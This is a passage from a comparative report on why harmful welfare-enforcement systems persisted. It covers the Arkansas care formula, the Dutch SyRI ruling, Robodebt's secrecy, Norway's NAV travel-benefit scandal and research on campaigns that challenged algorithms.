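Seven people in the programme sued in a state court on 26 January 2017, a year after the formula took effect. They argued that the Department of Human Services had not properly told the public what it was changing before it adopted the rule, so they did not have to prove that the formula was inaccurate. Within two weeks, the judge temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November and ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to exhaust the department's own appeals before suing.

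On 14 May 2018 the judge extended the protection to everyone, so the Arkansas Department of Human Services could not use the formula until it had adopted the rule properly. By the department's own account, he found that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change.

A procedural victory is weak because the agency can correct the procedure and carry on. The department adopted an emergency rule to keep using the formula. The judge held it in contempt for "willful defiance", but the Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The same newspaper, citing a court filing, reported that the federal Medicaid agency had meanwhile told Arkansas it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion. The state therefore needed a new method of assessment before it could give up the formula.

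Johnson and colleagues write that the formula ended about three years after it was introduced, which would be around the end of 2018. By then the lawsuit had taken nearly two years. The state later paid US$460,000 to three people whose care it had severely cut, but hundreds of others received no compensation. InterRAI did not have to pay anything.

### SyRI: a judgment about a law

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), had a legal basis from 2014. Municipalities and agencies such as the tax authority could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to approve a search for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. These searches concentrated on particular poor neighbourhoods and could legally combine 17 categories of records about residents, including work, housing, education, debts and benefits.

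An intermediary replaced people's names with codes, and software compared the combined records with a risk model. If someone matched, the intermediary restored the person's identity and the ministry's inspectorate examined the result. The inspectorate could then tell the participating agencies, in a risk report, that the person was worth investigating. The report did not create a debt or end a benefit. The government did not notify people individually that it had searched their records.

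That secrecy made an ordinary appeal almost impossible, because people did not know they had anything to appeal against. In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights organisations sued the Dutch state, and FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, joined them. Dutch law allows such organisations to sue in the public interest, so they did not need a client whom SyRI had wrongly flagged as a fraud risk.

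The District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. Dutch judges cannot test an act of parliament against the national constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a human rights treaty. The organisations relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Under that article, the state had to justify combining so many personal records, whether or not anyone was falsely accused as a result.

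The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, then asked whether the law struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against residents of poor neighbourhoods. They concluded that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough and declared that its SyRI provisions had no binding effect. In April, Tamara van Ark, the junior minister who had also been responsible for childcare policy, announced that the government would not appeal.

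Unlike the administrative judges in the childcare cases, the judges in The Hague were asked about the legislation itself and had to consider proportionality, because Article 8 requires it. Bringing a similar case would not have been enough for parents who needed their benefit restored, because a ruling on privacy would not have cancelled their debts. But the SyRI case shows that a Dutch court could stop a welfare enforcement system without waiting for a large number of victims.

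### A study of forty campaigns

Johnson and colleagues looked for patterns in a much wider set of cases. They built timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms from news reports, court papers and other public material. The algorithms ranged from chatbots and facial recognition to benefit systems, and organisations had abandoned 24 of them by the time of the study. The researchers divided the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. The Arkansas case fits them fairly well:

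| Phase | What happens | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn of the algorithm or its harm | Patients call Legal Aid in 2016 |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Advocates find the errors on diabetes and cerebral palsy |
| Dissemination | Critics reach a wider public | The press reports on patients left without care |
| Dialogue | The owner has to answer critics | The state defends the formula in court |
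| Decision | Somebody decides to repair, keep or abandon it | A judge bars the formula in May 2018 |
| Death | The owner phases it out and victims seek redress | The state changes its method and compensates a few people |

Products that people chose to use, such as chatbots, were abandoned faster than systems that governments applied to people who might not know about them. Media coverage often sped up the decision. Oregon's human services department dropped a four-year-old project for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story. Public notice also helped. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and researchers learned of a proposed care formula early enough to estimate its effects before the state introduced it, using assessments that home care nurses filled in for 1,200 patients.

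Most of the organisations that abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for Medicaid patients in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than US$40,000 on experts to obtain a settlement. The researchers also found that algorithms were harder to abandon when other procedures depended on them. Arkansas, for example, needed a new way to allocate care.

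The study's 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns in general. The researchers chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation, and they stopped adding cases when no new themes emerged. Failures that drew little attention would have been difficult to find. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so the predictive policing program PredPol counts, although dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

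The findings on speed are also uncertain. The researchers compared the cases by reading and coding them, so their statement that some factors made abandonment "significantly" more likely is not a claim of statistical significance. Severe harm may attract press coverage, but it might have ended the system even without that coverage. The researchers acknowledge that public sources seldom reveal an organisation's private reasons for abandoning a system, such as cost. They also searched mainly in English, which seems to have led to an error in one of their Dutch examples. They say that SyRI, the system stopped by a court, had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people. The court made no such finding, and the thousands of false accusations were part of the childcare benefits scandal.

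The study dates from early 2024, and the researchers warned that their six phases might not fit newer systems, including generative AI. This limitation matters little for MiDAS or Robodebt, which ran on fixed rules.

### Which differences might explain the speed?

| | MiDAS fraud findings | Arkansas care formula | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2013 | January 2016 | 2014 |
| First major lawsuit | April 2015 | January 2017 | March 2018 |
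| End | August 2015 | Around the end of 2018 | February 2020 |
| Launch to lawsuit | 18 months | 12 months | About 4 years |
| Lawsuit to end | 4 months | About 2 years | Almost 2 years |

Robodebt ended nine months after the Masterton case began, while the Arkansas formula and SyRI lasted longer after their lawsuits began. The systems differed more in how long they ran before these lawsuits. Robodebt had been running for about three and a half years when Masterton sued, whereas the lawsuits in Michigan and Arkansas began within 18 months of launch. Early litigation therefore looks important, at least when the government would struggle to defend the system in court.

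Organised claimants made the lawsuits harder to avoid, because a union or civil rights group can keep suing after an agency cancels one person's debt. But organisations also supported the Robodebt litigants, and lawyers represented the Dutch parents, so representation alone was not enough. The plaintiffs in Michigan, Arkansas and The Hague also had arguments that applied to everyone affected: lack of a fair hearing, inadequate public notice and intrusion into private life. The Dutch parents mostly had to argue about their own invoices and payments.

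Visible harm probably helped the challenge in Arkansas, where people lost care they had been receiving and called the same legal aid office in large numbers. In Michigan, some claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, which delayed their complaints. SyRI's effects were almost invisible, and it took the longest to reach a court. The organisations that challenged it did not need to show visible harm in court, so visibility seems to matter more for starting a challenge than for winning it.

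Michigan may have acted so much faster than Arkansas because its system was easier to replace. Michigan could stop automatic fraud findings, have staff make the decisions and keep paying benefits through the same software. Arkansas still needed a way to set everyone's care hours, and the federal government had ruled out its old method. SyRI was an additional search tool, so the Dutch government could give it up and still investigate fraud. Australia could also have returned to manual checks, but it would have lost the large savings it had budgeted for. Money cannot fully explain these differences, because Michigan also wanted more revenue from catching fraud.

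Three cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly since all three systems ended. A fair test would need to include systems that continued despite early lawsuits or intense criticism. Jordan's Takaful program, which uses an algorithm to allocate cash assistance, is one candidate. Critics objected publicly and the government refused to disclose the program's poverty indicators, but the program was still running when Johnson and colleagues completed their study.

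## Similar failures without algorithms: Norway's benefit cases and Irish care charges

Agencies in Norway and Ireland relied on human judgement rather than algorithms to decide who owed money, and they were also slow to correct their mistakes. This suggests that automation was not the main reason harmful systems kept running. In Norway, caseworkers wrongly stopped or reclaimed the benefits of people who had travelled to other European countries. In Ireland, the authorities unlawfully charged elderly people for residential care for nearly three decades.

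### What Norway got wrong

The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) made the mistake with three benefits: sick pay, an allowance for people caring for someone who is ill, and a work assessment allowance for people whose health limits their ability to work. The National Insurance Act required recipients to stay in Norway unless NAV gave them permission to go abroad, which it granted for up to four weeks a year.

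Norway is not in the EU, but since 1994 it has belonged to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's internal market to a few other countries. EEA rules take precedence over the Act and gave recipients the right to travel within the area without asking first. *On the Edge* (Eriksen and Ikdahl, 2025) explains that NAV treated people as rule-breakers for shopping in Sweden or visiting family in Germany.

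NAV did use technology to find these trips. It recorded people's internet addresses when they logged in and used them both for security and to check where recipients were, according to slides from the University of Oslo. But caseworkers applied the law, and they used the wrong rule. If someone had received more than about 60,000 kroner during unapproved trips, NAV often reported them to the police for fraud. These details come from NOU's *Blindsonen* ("The blind spot", 2020), the report of an official inquiry.

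| Count | Wrongful repayment demands | Everyone affected | Convictions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reports | About 2,400 | Not known | About 80 |
| NOU, July 2020 | About 1,100 | Over 4,000 | 75 (NAV's estimate) or 89 (prosecutors' estimate) |
| Eriksen and Ikdahl, 2025 | Not given separately | At least 7,510 | At least 64 |

The figure of 2,400 was too high. According to the news site newsinenglish.no, it came from a list of repayment demands that included some for trips outside the EEA, where NAV could still enforce the Norwegian rule. The total number of people affected has risen since 2020, perhaps partly because the 2020 estimate of repayment demands covered only the period from June 2012, when a new EU regulation on social security took effect in Norway. The Supreme Court later ruled that the practice had been unlawful since 1994. In some of the convictions, the person should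 have received a milder sentence rather than an acquittal.

The average wrongful demand was 92,000 kroner, and one was for more than a million. Rune Halseth, who chairs an association of victims, went to prison. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Fritt Ords Honnør til ofre for trygdeskandalen* (2026), Halseth recalled the looks from other prisoners and the shame of having relatives explain Halseth's absence.

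### How the agency, prosecutors and courts missed it

NAV's caseworkers followed internal instructions, called circulars, that turned the law into working rules but misinterpreted EEA law. When the new regulation took effect in 2012, the directorate that runs NAV had an official with only general knowledge of the subject check the revised text.

The directorate assumed that NAV's appeals unit or the National Insurance Court, the tribunal for benefit disputes, would correct any error. NAV overturned some decisions when people challenged its interpretation, but nobody changed the circulars, so caseworkers kept making the same mistake. Australia's Department of Human Services treated tribunal rulings against Robodebt in much the same way.

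Prosecutors and criminal courts largely relied on NAV to determine whether a person had been entitled to the money. Few defence lawyers noticed the EEA question. One who raised it was told that the accused had to follow "Norwegian rules". Even the Supreme Court accepted a prison sentence for someone who had gone abroad at times when NAV had no follow-up planned. It changed its position in July 2021, when a grand chamber acquitted the defendant in a reopened case (Supreme Court of Norway, *The "Nav case"*, 2021).

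NAV's director told parliament in 2020 that the agency had acted in good faith because its practice had been "confirmed year after year after year". This confirmation was weak evidence that the practice was lawful, since the courts had mostly relied on NAV's own interpretation of the law.

The labour ministry employed people who understood the EEA rules, and NAV's interpretation shocked them when they learned of it. But the ministry had no system for finding out how NAV applied the law.

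### Two more years after the first rulings

In June 2017 some members of the National Insurance Court began overturning NAV's decisions because the agency had not considered the EEA regulation. Other members kept deciding similar cases without mentioning the regulation, and the court's head did not convene a larger panel to settle the question. NAV's appeals unit found the rulings unclear, but that autumn it told the directorate about the disagreement.

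NAV continued the practice, so in November 2018 the National Insurance Court announced that it would refer the question to the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Norway. The directorate contacted the ministry only after this announcement. By late January 2019 both agreed that the National Insurance Court was right, but NAV did not tell its staff to change the practice until late June, and then only for future decisions. In mid-July its control unit warned that courts might have convicted innocent people. The government told the public on 28 October.

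Between August 2017 and the change of practice, NAV reported another 33 people to the police. A court convicted one defendant on 17 September 2019, more than seven months after the directorate had accepted that the practice was wrong. The director of public prosecutions testified that prosecutors acted the same day they received concrete information in October, and would have acted on an earlier warning.

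The practice continued for a little under two years after the appeals unit's message in autumn 2017, or for much longer if earlier warnings count.

### Was EEA law really a blind spot?

The inquiry described EEA law as a blind spot for virtually everyone involved, although two of its members dissented from its account. Its head, Finn Arnesen, concluded that nobody had knowingly acted wrongly, according to newsinenglish.no's *Still no accountability after NAV scandal*. University of Oslo researcher Øyvind Stiansen thinks the claim of ignorance has many weaknesses because NAV had several chances to correct itself. Law professors Eriksen and Ikdahl make a similar argument about the ministries.

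By 2009 NAV had asked the ministry for help with the EEA rules at least twice. The ministry replied that it saw no general need to give guidance, newsinenglish.no reports. After the National Insurance Court ruled that an unemployed person could not lose benefit for staying in another EEA country, NAV's director wrote again in June 2010 to ask whether the ruling might also affect the work assessment allowance. According to Eriksen and Ikdahl, the ministry seems to have considered only unemployment benefit. The government challenged the ruling, then dropped the case after the EFTA Court rejected its argument in 2013.

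In 2014 a working group of ministry officials and government lawyers examined how far Norway could restrict benefits paid abroad. They thought it would usually be "unrealistic" to defend a requirement that recipients be physically present in Norway, but also wrote that states were fairly free to limit benefits during long holidays abroad, as long as the rules did not discriminate. A minister who read both passages could have concluded that the practice was risky but not clearly illegal. The group's main task concerned people who lived abroad, which made it easier to overlook what the report implied for travellers.

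There is no sign that the government shared the report with NAV, the prosecutors or the courts. According to Yttredal (2026), in *Nekter fortsatt å gi innsyn*, the government had to release the report in spring 2026 but was still withholding documents about the follow-up that August. If the report counts as a credible warning, the practice continued for more than four and a half years after it. On this evidence, NAV's caseworkers probably did not know they were breaking the law, while some ministry officials knew enough to investigate further but did not.

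### Ireland and the Venice Commission's comparison

The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) discusses the Norwegian cases and the Irish charges in its assessment of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Ireland, doubts about the legal basis for charging residents of long-stay care arose repeatedly and grew over the years. The authorities also received repeated advice that the law did not solve the problem.

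They kept charging because they still trusted the legislation, a belief the Venice Commission calls "totally unfounded". It cites the Travers Report, a review of the affair, which noted too much reliance on legislation to deal with every situation. The Venice Commission does not say which officials or ministers received the advice, so its account leaves open whether the doubts stayed with lawyers and administrators or reached someone who could have ended the charges.

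The Venice Commission compared Ireland with the Netherlands because it saw the same overreliance on the law in both. Dutch officials had treated the courts' interpretation as final and had not considered changing the outcome through a policy decision. The resemblance is only partial, since Dutch officials could cite rulings in their favour, while the Irish authorities had advice against them. Norway's case was closer to the Dutch one because both involved rigid legislation against welfare fraud and too little internal or external control of the agency.

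These comparisons take up three paragraphs. The Venice Commission said it could not establish what had caused the failures. Two of the four experts who prepared the opinion came from Ireland and Norway, which may explain the choice of countries.

### What automation added

Harmful practices can persist without automation. Outside welfare, for example, gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen continued despite earthquakes. But automation can greatly increase the number of people an error affects.

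Robodebt allows a direct comparison, because officers had long averaged incomes by hand.

| Period | Reviews started |
|---|---|
| Manual checks before the scheme | About 20,000 a year |
| Whole scheme, July 2015 to November 2019 | Over 1 million people, or more than 230,000 a year |
| Online system at full operation, from September 2016 | 20,000 a week |

The department did not sustain the rate of 20,000 a week, which would be 52 times the manual rate. Over the whole scheme, more than a million people received letters, according to Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024) in *Robodebt*. That works out to an average of over eleven times the manual rate. The use of averaging probably grew even faster, because it had once been a last resort.

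Robodebt's speed also meant that it harmed many people before anyone could check it. By late January 2017, almost 100,000 people had debts based on averages, before either Terry Carney's first tribunal ruling or the Ombudsman's report had appeared. NAV took about seven years to issue an estimated 1,100 wrongful repayment demands. Norway has roughly a fifth of Australia's population, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

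Automation also removed people who would have seen the whole file. Clarke and colleagues describe lower labour costs as one of Robodebt's main aims. An experienced officer could have noticed that someone had lost their job halfway through the year. But Norwegian caseworkers handled files themselves and still made wrong decisions, because their instructions were based on a wrong interpretation of the law. Human review is more likely to catch a factual error than that kind of legal error.

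Robodebt calculated exact debts from an assumption about when people had worked, and such exactness can make a guess look like a finding. Older Centrelink software had a related problem. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), it produced debt calculations that were pages of arithmetic full of acronyms. Internal reviewers were short of time and often concentrated on basic questions, such as whether the person had a partner. It is hard to say how much the appearance of precision prolonged Robodebt, since Norwegian courts also deferred to NAV's caseworkers.

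Finally, software repeats a mistake identically, whereas NAV's staff were less consistent. *A Social Security Scandal with Deep Roots* (Talleraas, 2019), which studied their handling of sickness benefits in 2015 and 2016, found that the agency was following EEA rules and breaking them at the same time. Some recipients therefore got the right decision even though the agency's rule was wrong. Robodebt's calculation gave no such chance to a person who had lost a job and could not find old payslips.

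### Is a uniform error easier to correct?

Consistent errors can also be easier to correct. Once the Australian government accepted that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, it could cancel such debts as a group, without working out what each person had earned.

Norway had to review its case files, and by July 2020 NAV had assessed 14,409 repayment cases and changed 843 of them (about 6%). It had also reviewed the cases of 16,951 people whose benefits it had cut, stopped or refused, and changed the decisions for 877 (about 5%). Compensation was also slow. In August 2026 Yttredal reported that the board assessing victims' claims was deadlocked, and in November a European court turned down a complaint by three people (Skipperø, 2026, *Klagde til europeisk domstol, fikk nei*).

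*The Automated Welfare State* defends automation more broadly. It argues that Centrelink's early digital systems prevented some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff. On this view, the problem with Robodebt was the rush to put services online and the accompanying failures of design, law and oversight.

Uniform errors have a clearer advantage when repairing harm than when stopping it. Carney explained what was wrong with averaging in March 2017, but the scheme ran for another two years and eight months. People also need to know the method before they can challenge it, and most Robodebt recipients did not know it. The Dutch risk model applied one scorecard to everybody, but parents could not see it, and how much of the harm it caused is still disputed.

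Robodebt may have ended sooner because automation made the harm so widespread. Officials had averaged incomes for about twenty years with little public objection, whereas the online system became a national controversy within six months. However, the earlier averaging was probably wrong less often, because it usually followed an investigation. Affecting many people also does not guarantee attention. Income apportionment probably affected many more Australians than Robodebt, yet few people noticed, perhaps because the typical debt was small.

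## Secrecy: what was hidden, from whom, and whether disclosure ends a harmful system

### Four problems called opacity

Critics often call automated decisions opaque, which can mean several things. A calculation may be too complicated to follow. A decision letter may leave out the reasons. An agency may withhold records from courts, parliament or an ombudsman. Officials may know something that never reaches the people who run the agency. These problems need different remedies. Clearer letters to parents, for example, would not have brought Sandra Palmen's memo to a Dutch minister's attention.

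| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation too complicated to follow | No, only a year's pay divided by fortnights | The risk model, but not the repayment rule |
| Reasons missing from letters | Debt notices did not explain averaging | Officials did not always explain why they had refused a repayment plan |
| Records withheld from overseers | Social Services at first sent the Ombudsman only the favourable legal advice | The government left out the main passages when MPs first asked for Palmen's memo |
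| Knowledge that did not reach leaders | The head of Social Services did not know about the 2014 legal advice | Eric Wiebes did not know about Palmen's memo |

Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, so technical complexity cannot explain why the scheme survived. It was harder to find out what the department had done. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that some people who had won at the tribunal knew by February 2017 that a crude automated method was behind their debts. By March 2018 anyone interested knew this, but the government still kept the details secret.

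*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes similar barriers in the United States, where state governments had failed to tell people about automated decisions, explain them properly or say how to appeal. The same failures could occur when officials make decisions manually.

In the Netherlands, the risk model was hard to understand, even for the staff who used it. But the all-or-nothing rule, which probably caused much more of the debt, was public. The highest administrative court had upheld it repeatedly, and MPs knew enough about it to vote down a motion to soften it for the De Parel parents. Secrecy does more to explain why the group investigations and the label of "intent or gross negligence" escaped attention for so long.

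### Legal ways to keep records private

The Australian government refused to give the Senate its legal advice on Robodebt, as InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret* reports. It relied on legal professional privilege, which lets a client keep a lawyer's advice confidential. A Senate committee was not convinced that disclosure could harm the public interest, and Senator Rachel Siewert objected that the Senate had never accepted privilege as a reason to withhold information from it. The government held the privilege and could have waived it at any time, as it later did selectively for the Royal Commission.

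Section 34 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act separately protects Cabinet documents. O'Donovan (2023) explains in *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution* that the section exempts Cabinet submissions, official Cabinet records, documents written mainly to brief a minister on a submission, and drafts of all these. The exemption applies however strong the public interest in release. It can cover plain facts if releasing them would reveal a Cabinet discussion that the government has not officially disclosed.

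Justin Warren, an IT expert, asked for Robodebt's business case and budget assumptions. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the department identified 13 documents on 8 May 2017 and refused to release them, citing the Cabinet exemption, another exemption or both. The Information Commissioner ruled that Warren should have access to some of them, but the tribunal then ruled against him. The dispute was still in court more than six years after his request.

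Campaigners also asked for the brief that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015. Services Australia refused, arguing that the government had never officially disclosed Cabinet's role in approving the scheme. In November 2022 government lawyers raised Cabinet secrecy before the Royal Commission, asking it to weigh confidentiality against the public interest for each document. This delayed senior officials' evidence, according to The New Daily's *Legal arguments delay robodebt evidence* (2022).

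Officials could also keep information hidden without claiming an exemption. They could leave legal advice in draft and treat the question as unsettled, or keep adverse rulings at the tribunal's private first tier by not appealing. Carney counts about 210 such rulings against Robodebt.

The department kept other disputes away from the tribunal. People needed a formal "decision" before they could seek outside review, and the department refused to make one or delayed it. It also required two internal reviews, although the law required only one. Since 2024 the tribunal has been able to publish important rulings in anonymised form, but it has done so sparingly. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, compared with the 4,358 social security cases it finished between mid-October 2024 and the end of June 2025.

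The Dutch exception for officials' personal opinions had much the same purpose as Cabinet secrecy, which governments defend by arguing that officials will not write candidly if the public may read their advice.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found that the Robodebt briefs and Cabinet papers contained no candour that disclosure could have put at risk, and recommended repealing section 34. O'Donovan calls the scheme an ideal "control experiment", because officials knew their papers were protected and still did not give frank advice. The case shows that secrecy does not guarantee candour, but it cannot show that officials would write just as freely without secrecy, since there is no identical scheme under different rules to compare it with.

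The government rejected the recommendation. In October 2025 the independent MP Helen Haines asked why a new freedom of information bill would expand Cabinet secrecy instead, and Attorney-General Michelle Rowland replied that the premise was wrong (The Point, 2025).

### Would publication have stopped Robodebt?

The Canberra Times opinion article *A functioning FOI system could have stopped robodebt in its tracks* argues that releasing the documents would have revealed advice to the government that the scheme needed legislation, and shown that Cabinet had not heard about that advice. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, likewise said that making Cabinet documents public could have exposed and prevented the scheme, according to The Point's *New research on proposed FOI laws show it would block access* (2025).

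To prevent the harm, somebody would have had to obtain the papers and recognise the problem very early. This was possible, since a Senate committee asked about the data matching in June 2015, a month before the scheme began. But the scheme had not yet harmed anyone, and few outsiders had a reason to study it.

Exposure after the launch is more plausible. Anyone with both the February 2015 brief and the Cabinet proposal could have asked why the need for new legislation had disappeared.

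However, the Ombudsman's office had the brief and the 2014 legal advice by March 2017 and still accepted the department's explanation. Publication would have let journalists, opposition politicians and claimants' lawyers read the same documents, and they had less reason to accept that explanation. That would probably have ended the scheme sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

Peter Hanks and Carney had both made the legal argument against averaging in public by April 2018, without relying on the hidden documents. The documents mainly showed that officials had heard the same argument before the scheme began. Earlier disclosure would have made the scheme much harder for ministers to defend, and the documents later strengthened the victims' claim for more compensation.

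### Does access to evidence win cases?

Stewart examined 168 legal challenges to algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, housing, policing and benefits. The cases came from two legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys and press investigations. Stewart included a case only if an algorithm had played a material part in a harmful decision and a formal challenge had produced an outcome or a substantial record. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a court victory, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least US$50,000.

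| Evidence the challengers obtained | Resolved cases | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full: the data, the results, and either the system's logic or comparable cases | 51 | 45 (88%) |
| Partial: results or patterns only | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

Cases with full access did slightly worse than those with partial access because they included six lawsuits against online platforms. Courts examined the platforms' algorithms in detail, but American law shielded the companies from liability. Explanations made little difference. In four cases the challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

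Stewart does not claim that evidence caused the victories. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and defendants sometimes settle to avoid embarrassment. The classification is also a problem because Stewart recorded partial access in borderline cases if challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. A well-prepared case was therefore more likely to count as one with evidence.

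Stewart also classified every case alone, and some entries look wrong. The text describes three cases as defeats despite access to evidence, but the appendix lists them as having no access. SyRI appears under full access, although the Dutch government refused to disclose the system's risk model. Reclassifying a few cases would not close the gap of 84 percentage points, but the 9% figure is rough because it rests on only 11 cases.

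Robodebt and the childcare benefits scandal are both listed as successes with full access, but we can learn little from these entries about whether evidence can stop a system that is still running. The Royal Commission obtained the Robodebt papers about three years after averaging had stopped, and MPs saw the whole of Palmen's memo more than a year after the all-or-nothing rule had ended.

Stewart proposes letting people test a system, without access to its code, by changing their details and seeing whether the result changes. A Robodebt recipient could have entered the true dates of a job and seen the debt disappear. A Dutch parent could have found out whether nationality affected the risk score, but only through an intermediary such as a licensed representative, because Stewart would not allow direct testing of fraud detection systems. The all-or-nothing rule would have needed a different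 remedy, because parents could already see how it affected them.

### Other ways to resist a challenge

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied how organisations respond when people challenge their algorithms. They collected 87 possible cases from the AI Incident Database, press reports and earlier research, including Johnson and colleagues' study of forty campaigns. They kept the 43 cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. Robodebt is not one of these cases, but its history includes close parallels to all six types of response they found.

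| Response | Example from the study | Parallel in Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | The scheme's defenders blamed averaging on people who had not engaged with the department |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed to patients whose care hours had risen | Human Services insisted that a letter asking for information was not an error |
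| Restricting challenges | The facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | Human Services delayed the formal decisions people needed before an outside review |
| Justifying the algorithm | Boris Johnson called Britain's exam-grading algorithm "robust" | Stuart Robert cited accuracy figures that he knew could not be right |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret | The department refused Warren's request for documents |
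| Making small concessions or delaying | Idaho took years to make changes it had agreed to in a settlement | Human Services improved its letters in 2017 but kept averaging |

An organisation can use most of these responses even after the information it hid becomes public. Pi and colleagues classify the Dutch government's response as justifying the algorithm and avoiding scrutiny. Their short account of the case repeats the claim that the algorithm used dual nationality, which the surviving scorecards do not support. They also relied on public sources, so they could not see disputes that organisations settled quietly or organisations' private reasons for responding as they did.

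In the disputes that ended fastest, people could see the harm, trace it to a particular decision and point to an easy alternative. In August 2020, Britain withdrew its exam-grading algorithm within days because it could use teachers' grades instead.

Idaho's case was much slower. Patients sued over the Medicaid formula in 2012, and when the state claimed the formula was a trade secret, they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the state in contempt over the delays and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was still unfinished in 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude that publicity cannot make up for weak enforcement. Their evidence is a comparison of selected cases, but Idaho is a good example of the problem.

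### What disclosure needs beside it

Publicity is sometimes enough to end a system, as it was with Oregon's child maltreatment project. In 2021 California reversed mass lockouts of benefit claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, although the challengers had obtained no evidence about the system, according to Stewart.

Disclosure was not enough to end the harm in the two main cases. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers first reported on it. The all-or-nothing rule lasted 26 months after the Dutch Ombudsman published his findings on the CAF 11 families. In both countries, the people who learned of the harm could criticise the government but could not order it to stop.

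Robodebt ended when the government faced a court that could stop it. But a court needs a legal reason to intervene, and Carney doubts that a lawful scheme with the same faults would have ended without a change of government. Carney also cites Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. After adverse findings about how it treated irregular earnings, the government decided that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

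Australia has since given the tribunal's president the power to refer a recurring problem to ministers, departments and an advisory council. A department has three months to tell the council what it has done about a referral, but nothing guarantees that it will fix the problem. The first referral concerned income apportionment, and the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

The SyRI case shows that a court can end a system without seeing how it works, if the judges count the secrecy against the government. By contrast, when Australia's Human Services department left Carney's legal questions unanswered in March 2017, it lost only that one case and went on using the same method against everyone else.

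## Divided responsibility, savings targets and routine

When Terry Carney ruled against Robodebt in March 2017, lawyers at Human Services read the ruling and found no error of law in it, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. Officials already knew about the ruling, so secrecy cannot explain why they continued. Researchers who study failing policies mostly look at how governments divide work and money, and seldom attribute the failures to malice.

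### What officials take as given

Van der Heijden and Kuipers study what they call policy inaction, in which officials don't intervene in a failing policy even though they could. Their theory builds on the American organisation scholar Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that people in organisations base their decisions on "decision premises", the goals, roles and reporting lines they take as given. For example, a junior analyst in a labour market unit will ask what almost any piece of news means for employment.

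Officials cannot examine everything, so they settle for a response that seems good enough and concentrate on whatever affects their own unit. They tend to play down information that conflicts with the unit's main goal. These choices add up as new staff learn the same assumptions and managers at each level pass on only part of what they hear. When nobody intervenes, staff take this as a sign that the practice is sound.

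Van der Heijden and Kuipers illustrate the theory with the childcare benefits scandal and the earthquakes that gas extraction caused in the Dutch province of Groningen. They used laws, policy memos and inquiry reports, but relied heavily on officials' and ministers' sworn testimony. They selected 35 hearings on childcare benefits and 23 on Groningen, then sorted the reasons witnesses gave by type of premise. For example, they classified "the law says" as a goal and "we are only executing" as a premise about reporting lines.

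### Groningen and the four mechanisms

In the 1960s the Dutch state agreed with Shell and Exxon to earn as much as possible from Groningen's gas without disturbing the energy market. An expert committee reported in 1993 that extraction could cause earthquakes, but it expected them to be mild, and officials saw no need to investigate further. By 2003 the province was having more than ten earthquakes a year. A new mining act passed around that time left the same small group in charge.

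After an earthquake at Huizinge in 2012, the head of the state mining regulator warned that gas extraction should stop as quickly and completely as possible. The minister ordered more research, and extraction rose in 2013 and 2014. A parliamentary inquiry later counted 1,615 earthquakes in total.

Van der Heijden and Kuipers identify four mechanisms in the two cases:

| Mechanism | Groningen | Childcare benefits |
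|---|---|---|
| Staff stop questioning a formal goal | Officials judged new information by its effect on gas revenue | Officials repeated that childcare was not free and saw parents as possible fraudsters |
| Specialised units narrow what staff notice | The unit in charge dealt with the energy market and had no policy on managing risk | Social Affairs treated childcare as labour market policy and saw hardship as a series of isolated cases |
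| Warnings lose urgency as they move up | The regulator had once dealt with the minister, but later had to go through increasingly junior officials | The tax authority's concerns entered Social Affairs at the fourth level of its hierarchy |
| Fixed roles let each body avoid responsibility | A senior official testified that safety was not his task | The tax authority said it only carried out the law, while Social Affairs called the hardship an implementation problem |

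The third mechanism fits the De Parel case well. Tax officials later described their unease about the repayment rule as a "tummy ache". Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, answered that no memo had ever mentioned a tummy ache. He read the 2014 note on De Parel mainly as a warning about leniency, as anyone worried about fraud could easily have done.

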